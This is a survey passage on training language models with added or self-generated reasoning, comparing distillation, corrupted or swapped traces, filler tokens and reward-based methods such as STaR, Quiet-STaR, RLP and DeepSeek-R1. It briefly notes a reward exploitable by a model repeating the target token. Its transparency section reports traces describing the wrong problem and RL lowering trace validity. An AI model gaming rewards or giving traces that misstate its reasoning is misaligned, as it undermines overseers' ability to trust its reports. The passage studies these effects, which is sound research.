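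### How much comes from the teacher?

Wang and colleagues found that a weaker teacher can produce a better student, which suggests that students don't improve only by absorbing a stronger model's skill. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, they replaced their usual mid-training teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series. The student did better on six of eight benchmarks, the same on one and slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond. Its MATH-500 score rose from 72.0% to 75.5% and its AIME 2024 score from 11.7% to 17.7%. The researchers think the smaller model's thoughts may be easier to learn from.

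The result is weaker evidence against distillation than the models' sizes suggest. The student had twice as many parameters as its teacher, but the teacher was stronger in mathematics. DeepSeek had trained the teacher on DeepSeek-R1's output, and it scored 83.1% on MATH-500. The student scored 59.8% when it received only the fine-tuning, and it never caught up with the teacher on that test. On MMLU-Pro, which draws more on general knowledge, the student scored 54.1% and the teacher 35.5%. The student may have learned DeepSeek-R1's ways of working through problems indirectly, through the teacher, and applied them to knowledge it already had, which would fit both results.

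A teacher closer to the student's own level makes a better test. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used Gemma2-9B as the student and its instruction-tuned version as the teacher. They took 150,000 short excerpts from mathematics and science pages and 150,000 from American court opinions. Before each excerpt they placed a thought in which the writer recalls background knowledge, decides what to say and checks it. In one legal example, the writer looks for a reason to redact a ruling, settles on the harm to the companies' competitive position, and checks the protective order for exceptions. The court's finished paragraph follows.

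The models were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. On MMLU the base model scored 65.8%. Training on plain science text raised this to 67.3%, and training on science text with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. With legal text, the scores were 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. The thoughts therefore added 1.8 points for science and 1.4 for law, far less than in the experiments with reasoning models as teachers.

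The thoughts helped mainly on difficult questions. Ishibashi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the questions into five levels of difficulty. The thoughts made little difference on the two easiest levels but added 7.9 points on the hardest, for both kinds of text. Training on legal thoughts also raised scores in science and mathematics by 4.3 points over the base model. Plain legal text raised them by 2.2, so about half of that gain did not depend on the thoughts.

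All the models were trained on the same excerpts six times, which comes to about 221 million tokens for the plain science text and 515 million for the version with thoughts. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore also compared scores at equal token counts partway through training, and the models with thoughts were still ahead. The test prompt remains a weakness. It contained two examples with thoughts between special tags, a format that only the models with thoughts had been trained to write. The plain models had to learn it from the two examples, which may have lowered their scores more on questions that need long reasoning.

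Ruan and colleagues went further and had the student model write the thoughts itself, but they first ran an experiment with a teacher. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text, on which they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Every version had a budget of 8 billion training tokens. The model scored 5.7% on MATH with repeated plain text, 11.2% with 8 billion tokens of new plain text, 19.4% with pages that GPT-4o-mini had rephrased with reasoning steps, and 25.4% with thoughts. GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than TinyLlama, so this experiment can't rule out distillation. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a 2026 paper that inserts similar thoughts into long documents, raises the same concern about a more powerful generator.

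Their second experiment, which they call bootstrapping, needs GPT-4o-mini only at the start. TinyLlama first trains on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. The resulting model can read a passage and propose a thought that might lie behind it. It can also estimate how probable a thought and a passage are together. It then annotates a fresh corpus of 1.92 billion tokens. For each passage $x$ it proposes four thoughts, and each thought $z$ receives a weight

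$$w = \frac{p(z)\, p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model proposes $z$ after reading the passage. (All three probabilities also depend on the text before the passage.) The procedure picks one of the four at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and puts it in the training corpus.

The divisibility example, in which a made-up writer either does the algebra or guesses, can illustrate the effect of the weights. Suppose a crude early model, shown "890", proposes each explanation half the time. With the probabilities from that example, the algebra gets a weight of $0.3 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.54$ and the guess gets $0.7 \times 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.014$. If the model proposed a single thought, the corpus would contain the algebra 50% of the time. With four weighted proposals, it would contain the algebra about 91% of the time, and most of the failures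 would come from the one case in sixteen where all four proposals are guesses. As the number of proposals grows, the share approaches the 97% that Bayes' rule gives.

The selected thoughts are therefore better, on average, than those the model would write in one attempt, and nobody has to check an answer. But the probabilities come from the model itself, so a false thought also receives a high weight if it is probable under the model and helps predict the text.

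A new copy of the original TinyLlama then trains on the annotated corpus and annotates the same documents again for the next round. Accuracy on MATH rose through the third round, and through the fourth when Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's training questions before testing it. Every round used the same documents and the same starting model, so only the thoughts could account for the improvement. The models trained on thoughts also beat a model trained on the plain documents for the same number of tokens. The trained models did better when the annotating model proposed more thoughts per passage, up to eight. In a variant of the experiment, a single model kept training on new documents, and it did better when its latest checkpoint wrote the thoughts than when an earlier one did.

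Bootstrapping is the best evidence so far that added thoughts do more than transfer a stronger model's skill to a weaker one, because GPT-4o-mini's first batch of thoughts can't explain why the third round was better than the second. But TinyLlama is very small, the corpus was almost entirely mathematical, and the equal token counts leave out the computation used to generate four thoughts for every passage. On GSM8K, scores with examples in the prompt fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of the plain models, and the decline disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematics weakened the model's ability to understand ordinary language, which word problems require.

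### Newer tests and released models

Later experiments with other kinds of text have had more mixed results. *REER-PT* (2026) describes two models with 680 million parameters and identical training settings, one trained on an ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus with short explanations of how each context leads to what follows. It reports that the explanations can improve performance. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) turns each paper into a plan followed by its sections, with deliberation before each section, which lengthens the typical document from 11,000 tokens to 28,000 or more. Compared with training on the same papers as plain text, this improved the model's writing, its understanding of papers and its handling of long inputs, but left its general reasoning unchanged. The added thoughts seem to have mainly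 taught the model how to write papers.

*It's All Training* (2026), which describes a corpus called SYNTH and the openly released Baguettotron models, includes the most careful recent control. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning traces, which smaller models generated mostly from Wikipedia articles. The traces use a compressed shorthand with symbols for steps, checks and degrees of certainty. The developers retrained their 600-million-parameter model without the traces. They used the same examples, with the questions and answers unchanged, and matched the number of tokens and updates, so the model without traces was trained on each example more times.

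On 22 multiple-choice tests the traces made almost no difference, with average scores of 41.8% without them and 42.2% with them. On eight tests with open-ended answers, the averages were 22.0% without traces and 24.3% with them. Some individual scores changed much more. Without traces, the model scored 10.0 points lower on NuclearQA, a test of nuclear science, and 3.9 points higher on ConflictQA. The developers also trained two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia pages and one on educational PDFs. Even after extra post-training, these trailed the SYNTH model by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. For this small model, most of the benefit came from the selected content and the question-and-answer form, and the written reasoning added a little. Traces attached to questions may behave differently from thoughts attached to ordinary pages, but no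 test of thoughts on ordinary pages has kept so many conditions the same.

Several developers have already included written reasoning in their models' training before post-training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measures how often models write "wait", a word reasoning models often use to interrupt themselves. OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used it at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during pretraining, and 4.03 times after a mid-training stage that included reasoning traces. Two released base models whose pretraining had included reasoning data, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, used it at similar rates to OLMo-3 after mid-training. These developers added reasoning traces, which differ from web pages with thoughts inserted. The counts show that the models picked up a way of writing, which doesn't by itself make their answers better.

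### What the benchmarks measure

In nearly all of these tests, "more capable" means better at answering mathematics, science, programming or multiple-choice questions after writing out the reasoning. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per question. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on thoughts wrote more on hard questions than the models trained without them, and their gains came on those questions. This fits the theory, since a transformer has its extra computing power only while it is writing.

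It also means that the gains depend on the model starting to reason in the right way. When Ruan and colleagues made their best model reason in ordinary text, without the markers that had enclosed thoughts in its training text, its MATH score fell from 25.4% to 20.3% and its GSM8K score from 33.6% to 23.0%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that the word that triggers reasoning can be arbitrary. In the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. After editing that data and retraining the model, the researchers could elicit reasoning with the word "Chicken".

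It is much less clear whether training on thoughts also improves a model's answers when it doesn't write any thoughts. BoolQ is the closest to a test of this, because Wang and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt for the other four benchmarks in the 100-billion-token experiment but not for BoolQ. The BoolQ score rose from 66.5% to 75.0%, the smallest gain of the five.

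## Does it matter what the added thoughts say?

Some of the gain from added thoughts may come from imitating a capable teacher, or from practice in writing at length, rather than from the reasoning itself. To test this, researchers have replaced the thoughts with other generated text, or damaged them, and measured how much of the gain remained.

### Thoughts compared with rephrasings

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, compared thoughts with rephrasings, both written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a 300-million-parameter student on 200 million tokens of real web text, repeated as many times as was useful. With nothing added, the student reached a loss of 3.55 on new web text. Shuffling 32 Wikipedia-style rewrites of each document into the training data lowered the loss to 3.41. Joining all the rewrites of a document into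 one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, lowered it to about 3.37.

To make the version with thoughts, the researchers cut each document into equal pieces and inserted a rationale at every cut, explaining how the text after it follows from the text before. With 32 rationales per document, the loss fell to about 3.34. They estimate that a model trained on plain text would need 1.80 times as much text to do as well, compared with 1.48 times to match shuffled rephrasings and 1.64 times to match stitched ones. Average accuracy on three easy question-answering benchmarks rose by 9% with thoughts, 5% with shuffled rephrasings and 6% with stitched ones.

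The new web text contained no thoughts, so training on thoughts can help a model a little even when it writes none. But of the 0.21 improvement, shuffled rephrasings alone gave 0.14, or two-thirds, and stitching them together raised this to about 0.18. If the experiment had compared thoughts only with plain text, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the thoughts.

The last 0.03 may come from the reasoning. The thoughts achieved more than the rephrasings even though they were shorter, averaging 424 tokens against 708. Both kinds of megadoc also let the student train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When Kim, Kotha and colleagues used the training settings that suited shuffled rephrasings, the megadocs kept an advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of generations.

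They were more worried about distillation with the thoughts than with the rephrasings. Their generator was about 27 times the student's size, and the prompt asked it to supply missing background knowledge. They point out that a larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more from the same generated text than the small one, although it was closer to the generator in ability. This is only a partial answer, because the larger student was still much weaker than the generator and could probably learn more from the text than the small one could. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved by training on its own rephrasings, but it didn't involve thoughts. For thoughts, the bootstrapping experiment by Ruan and colleagues remains the better evidence.

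### Thoughts that belong to another problem

A more drastic test pairs each problem with the reasoning from a different one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model first wrote a trace, a log of the cells that the standard search algorithm A* would explore, and then a path from start to goal. A program can check every line of this log. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, using paths alone, paths with correct traces, or paths with traces swapped between mazes. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which already had general pretraining, on 50,000 mazes with traces in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved for the type used in training and for an unfamiliar type with longer corridors.

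| Training text | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, unfamiliar mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

For the small model, swapped traces, which log the wrong maze, were as useful as correct ones. In training on a different type of maze, with open areas and loops, swapped traces did much better than correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). A second training run with a different random start gave a similar result.

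Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with this, but the scores in the table seem inconsistent with it. Swapped traces did slightly worse than no traces on both types of maze, while correct traces added 21 points on the unfamiliar type. Every version scored close to 100% on familiar mazes, so that comparison isn't very informative. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-8B may have been trained on maze problems earlier and needed only to learn the answer format.

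A later study by an overlapping group found that swapped traces didn't help on arithmetic even in a small model. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems that take up to 15 operations. A typical problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given a chain of statements about manatees and their organs. Besides swapping traces, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the opening sentences of some traces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

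| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Correct trace | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Swapped trace | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |

Accuracy with swapped traces was 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% with no trace at all. Most of the correct answers with swapped traces were to short problems, which the model could solve without any working. On longer problems, only traces that belonged to the problem helped, though they could be partly unreadable. When the first tenth of the sentences was scrambled, no trace passed the checker, but accuracy was as high as with clean traces. A trace usually opens with quantities that the problem states or almost states, so the model can probably do without those sentences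 as long as the later calculation is intact.

The theory of fixed-depth networks may explain why arithmetic and mazes differ. In a long sum, the model needs each intermediate value to compute the next, and a trace swapped in from another problem doesn't supply those values. In a maze, the answer is a sequence of moves, so the model can build on each move as it writes the path. A swapped trace may still help the model learn which cells are neighbours and how distances add up, since these facts are the same in every maze. Neither paper tested this explanation.

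### Wrong numbers and broken order

The experiment closest to current practice is in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with solutions damaged in various ways. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC23 and OlympiadBench.

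| Fine-tuning data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, although each step was still sensible and about the right problem. The model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Training on steps from other problems made the model 12 points worse than no training, the opposite of what happened with the small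 maze models.

The results don't fully support the claim about content. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain one mistake among dozens of correct steps. The result for corrupted digits is also less surprising than it looks, because the right digit remains the best prediction. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% where the random digit happens to match), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model learns to write nonsense and its accuracy drops to 2.7%. Training therefore worked with a lot of noise in the content, but some of the content had to survive. The student model could also do arithmetic before the experiment, unlike a model in pretraining.

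Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three points.

Other work also finds that a thought's usefulness depends on more than its correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers can train a student better than correct solutions written by people, partly because the model-written solutions are closer to what the student would write anyway. This similarity may also explain why Wang and colleagues got a better student from the weaker teacher. In another test, they told the teacher to focus on a random point in each document. The student's MATH-500 score barely changed, from 72.0% to 72.2%, so the exact subject of a thought may matter little as long as it concerns the document.

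### Dots in place of words

If extra computation were the whole benefit of a written thought, a row of dots should work just as well, because each dot gives the model another position at which to process the question. But dots can't record an intermediate result, so they should help mainly with work the model can do in parallel.

Early results were mostly negative for ordinary models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. The paper's own small transformers could use dots in place of a chain of thought on some artificial tasks, but only after special training, with supervision that the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as specific and dense. Goyal and colleagues had already trained models with a special "pause" token and delayed the answer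 until the last pause. This improved scores on several benchmarks when the pauses were present in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025).

Newer models can sometimes use filler without such training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a string of counting numbers came before the answer, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains in open models on four types of task, as long as the filler came between the question and the answer.

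*Think Fast* (2026) didn't find the same effect across a broader set of benchmarks. Adding between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens made practically no difference on average, though repeating the question modestly helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. The choice of filler matters too. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most types of filler badly damaged a model's multiplication when the prompt contained ten examples, and repeating the word "pause" lowered its score by 78.9 points. Some fillers made the model abandon the short answer format and write extremely long responses.

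Extra computation can therefore explain a few points on some tasks. It seems too weak to explain the 31-point gain on GSM8K that Wang and colleagues reported, although their model was so different that the comparison is rough. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using a model trained to stop and think while writing a program. Replacing the content of the model's thoughts with padding lowered its performance moderately, so the words contributed something beyond the extra computation.

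### What irrelevant thoughts mean for transparency

Swapped traces raised a model's accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, which is a real gain in capability. But the result also counts against transparency, because anyone who reads the model's trace to learn how it found the path is reading about a different maze. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to understand this, which is that written tokens can store the state of a computation for the network to use later, even if the network doesn't use them according to their English meaning.

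If damaging the thoughts removes the gain, as with long arithmetic problems, their content must matter to the answers. That is encouraging for transparency, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular thought is sound. Puduppully and colleagues checked the traces written by the model they had trained only on correct ones. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations, more than in any problem it was trained on. About half of those invalid traces had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

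Rewarding correct answers can widen this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train the model they had trained on correct traces for mazes with loops. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. An invalid trace doesn't prove that the network's internal computation was wrong. Neither study measured faithfulness, which requires a different kind of experiment.

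These findings probably don't carry over unchanged to large models trained on natural text. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models and artificial problems. Irrelevant reasoning helped only the small maze models. It had no effect on Qwen3-8B and made the 32-billion-parameter model worse, which suggests that relevance matters more when a model can already solve many of the problems. The tolerance for wrong details seems more likely to carry over, at least in mathematics, since it appeared in the largest model tested.

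Thoughts added to web pages also contain facts, and none of these experiments tested whether a student learns the false ones. A model that knows arithmetic can learn from a solution full of wrong digits without forgetting how to add, but it may learn a false fact from a teacher's remark that pigeons are flightless. An augmented web corpus also mixes relevant thoughts with poor ones, and mixtures did badly in the maze experiments. With a smaller training set, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped them all.

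The obvious way to test whether the content matters is to take a corpus like that of Wang and colleagues, swap the thoughts between documents, and train a model on the result. The thoughts would have the same length and style and come from the same teacher, but they would no longer match their documents. Nobody appears to have published such a test on ordinary pretraining text.

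## What is gained by rewarding a model's own reasoning?

Developers can let a model write its own thoughts, rather than imitate a teacher's, and reward those that help it predict the text, lead to the right answer or contain only correct steps. Such rewards have produced large gains in capability, though some of the most striking gains are smaller when the comparison model also receives ordinary post-training.

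### From right answers to ordinary text

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates today's reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions. They discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the rest, and had the improved model attempt the questions again. This filtering amounts to an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

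A question the model never gets right contributes nothing to this loop. For those questions, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint from the training example. In one demonstration, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is "grocery cart". The model only has to explain the answer, which is easier than finding it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life.

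| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A small model improved a lot by training on its own reasoning, with only a handful of examples written by people. For comparison, a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. But the small model had to get some answers right before it could learn this way, and GPT-2 was too weak for this method even on addition.

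*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for questions by training Mistral 7B, another open model, to write a short thought after every token of a web page. A small added network sets how much the thought may change the model's next prediction. Each thought's reward is the log probability of the next few real tokens after it, minus the average for the other thoughts written at the same place. In one example, a page gives the formula for magnesium nitride and then says that the compound "can be". In its thought, the model starts to write out the reaction, with magnesium as an ingredient, which makes the real continuation, "formed by heating the metal", easier to predict.

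After training on mathematical web pages, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, with no training on either benchmark. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more. The thoughts made little difference on an average token, and the improvement was concentrated in tokens that were hard to predict, like the "890" in the divisibility example.

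The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer directly, using only its short hidden thoughts. When it also wrote out its working and the researchers took the most common of eight answers, the hidden thoughts raised accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7%. That test had 128 questions, so the gain was about nine correct answers. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model generates many tokens of thought for every token of text.

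Some of the useful thoughts involved little reasoning. In one, the model predicted the phrase "the more difficult" before a passage that called one part of a proof the "trickiest for students".

### Rewarding a correct prediction

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. A smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to predict, and the larger model made eight attempts at each. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the real text and 0 if it didn't. Dong and colleagues argue that the reward in *Quiet-STaR* is easy to exploit, because a model can raise it by repeating the target token inside the thought.

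Before this training, reasoning first made the model's predictions much worse. On the hardest tokens, it was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time with reasoning, about three points above the earlier score for direct prediction. The model could write up to 8,192 tokens to predict one, which takes a lot of compute, so the method makes more sense as practice in reasoning than as a way to predict text.

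That practice modestly improved accuracy on other tests, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. Dong and colleagues then gave both models further reinforcement learning on 256 questions with checkable answers and tested them on 200 others. The model with the earlier practice scored 58.3%, against 52.7% for the one without it, a difference of about eleven questions.

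Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same mathematical text in the ordinary way. Its score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. The new method's large advantage over this control mostly reflects the damage that training on plain text can do to a model that has already learned to reason. Tan and colleagues saw a milder form of this damage with Qwen3-8B. The comparison with the untouched starting model is therefore more informative. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and didn't try their method on a base model.

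### Rewarding a better prediction

*RLP*, from NVIDIA, starts from base models. It rewards a thought by how much the thought raises the log probability of the next token in the text, compared with the log probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that isn't given the thought.

The update depends on how a thought's reward compares with the rewards of others written at the same place. Suppose the model gives the real token probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 after four different thoughts, and the copy gave it 0.10. The rewards are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and −0.69, with an average of 0.35. Training makes the first two thoughts more likely and the other two less likely, including the one that left the probability at 0.10. If every thought lowers the probability, the least harmful one still becomes more likely because it did better than the others.

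When a token is very hard to predict, this reward is more informative than one that gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.04 also earns 1.39. Under the 0-or-1 reward, the same thought would earn nothing in 96 attempts out of 100.

The copy has to lag behind the model. After each update, the copy's parameters become a weighted average of their old values (99.9%) and the model's new ones (0.1%). A copy that never changed would become a poor comparison as the model changed, but the rewards would shrink towards zero if the copy always matched the model exactly.

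The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. Every version of a model gets the same post-training, which is fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Model | Base model | After more plain text | After RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with post-training | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8 | not tested | 61.3 |
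| Nemotron-Nano-12B with post-training | 65.3 | not tested | 68.1 |

For the 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's gain of 18.5 points shrinks to 2.8 after post-training. RLP more than doubled the model's score on MMLU-Pro, from 24.2% to 53.1%, but post-training without RLP raised it to 61.8%. So the model would have acquired most of the early gain anyway. Some of that gain may have come from learning to give a readable final answer, since an earlier version of the model, trained on only 4 trillion tokens, scored 11.6% on MMLU, well below chance.

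Even the remaining 2.8 points aren't uniform. On science questions after post-training, the version with RLP led by 5.6 points when the researchers took one answer per question, but trailed by 2.0 when they sampled four and averaged the accuracy. The smaller model's gain on science was more consistent, at about three points with either scoring method.

The RLP experiments control for compute better than those on the other predictive rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 170 million tokens of questions and answers that call for reasoning, and estimated that this, including writing all the thoughts, took as much compute as plain training on about 6 billion tokens. The base model averaged 34.2%. Plain training raised this to 35.0% on the same 170 million tokens and to 38.0% on 6 billion, while RLP raised it to 43.4%. RLP also worked on academic papers (41.7%) and on question-and-answer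 pairs from web pages (42.1%), so it doesn't depend on a corpus of difficult problems.

They also compared their reward with Dong and colleagues' 0-or-1 reward, using the same base model. RLP averaged 43.4% and the 0-or-1 reward 41.7% when both used the same input text. With the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% and the 0-or-1 reward 35.7%. RLP's developers ran both methods, and no independent comparison is available to confirm the size of the gap.

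Several papers now vary this approach. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next segment of a document as the target, and Tan and colleagues use a similar target in mid-training. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the approach to models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. In its control experiment, plain training on the same text barely changed scores on general benchmarks. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects to all such rewards because predicting the text is only a stand-in for reasoning well. It rewards success at the task instead.

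### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

The largest gains have come from questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. Simple rules checked the final answer and the format, and nobody supplied worked solutions. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write much longer chains of thought.

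The algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine how much more or less likely training makes each attempt. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. STaR had the same problem with questions it never solved, which is why it added hints.

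Training with reinforcement learning alone was also slow and produced badly structured output that mixed languages, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on examples of long reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME. Hu and colleagues call this combination of imitation and reward the dominant recipe for reasoning models.

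DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the smaller model, copying a much stronger one worked better and took less compute. This doesn't mean that imitation is better in general, since DeepSeek first had to train the stronger model by reward.

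### Does the reward add new ability?

A model that solves a problem after training may have been able to solve it before, but only occasionally. To find out, researchers let the model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

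Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 1.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 99% chance of solving the easier one at least once and a 92% chance of solving the harder one. Now suppose training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 50% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises to 25%, but the model can no longer solve the harder problem, however many times it tries.

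In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that the reward mainly makes existing solutions more reliable and doesn't add new ones.

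One weakness of this test is that a model given many attempts can find the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one, and a base model's guesses are probably better than random. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand for this reason, but a count of right answers alone can overstate what a base model can work out.

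*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, gave the main reply. After much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, their model found solutions that the base model never produced. Hu and colleagues suggest both results can be correct, because a reward can teach a model to combine steps it already knows how to take. In experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning led to new combinations of skills if the model had first learned the basic skills separately. When the model had instead learned from complete reasoning traces, the same reward didn't help it generalise.

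Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves within many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this drop to the fine-tuning that usually comes first. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. In the version saved after 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When the team first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning still raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share solved within 32 attempts.

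This is good evidence that the narrowing isn't an inevitable effect of the reward. It doesn't settle the dispute about new ability, because the base model might catch up with more than 32 attempts. The early results were also inconsistent. Some runs on versions trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the published figures omit them. Fine-tuning did much better when the solutions were more varied. With about 23 solutions per problem, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on success within 8 and 32 attempts.

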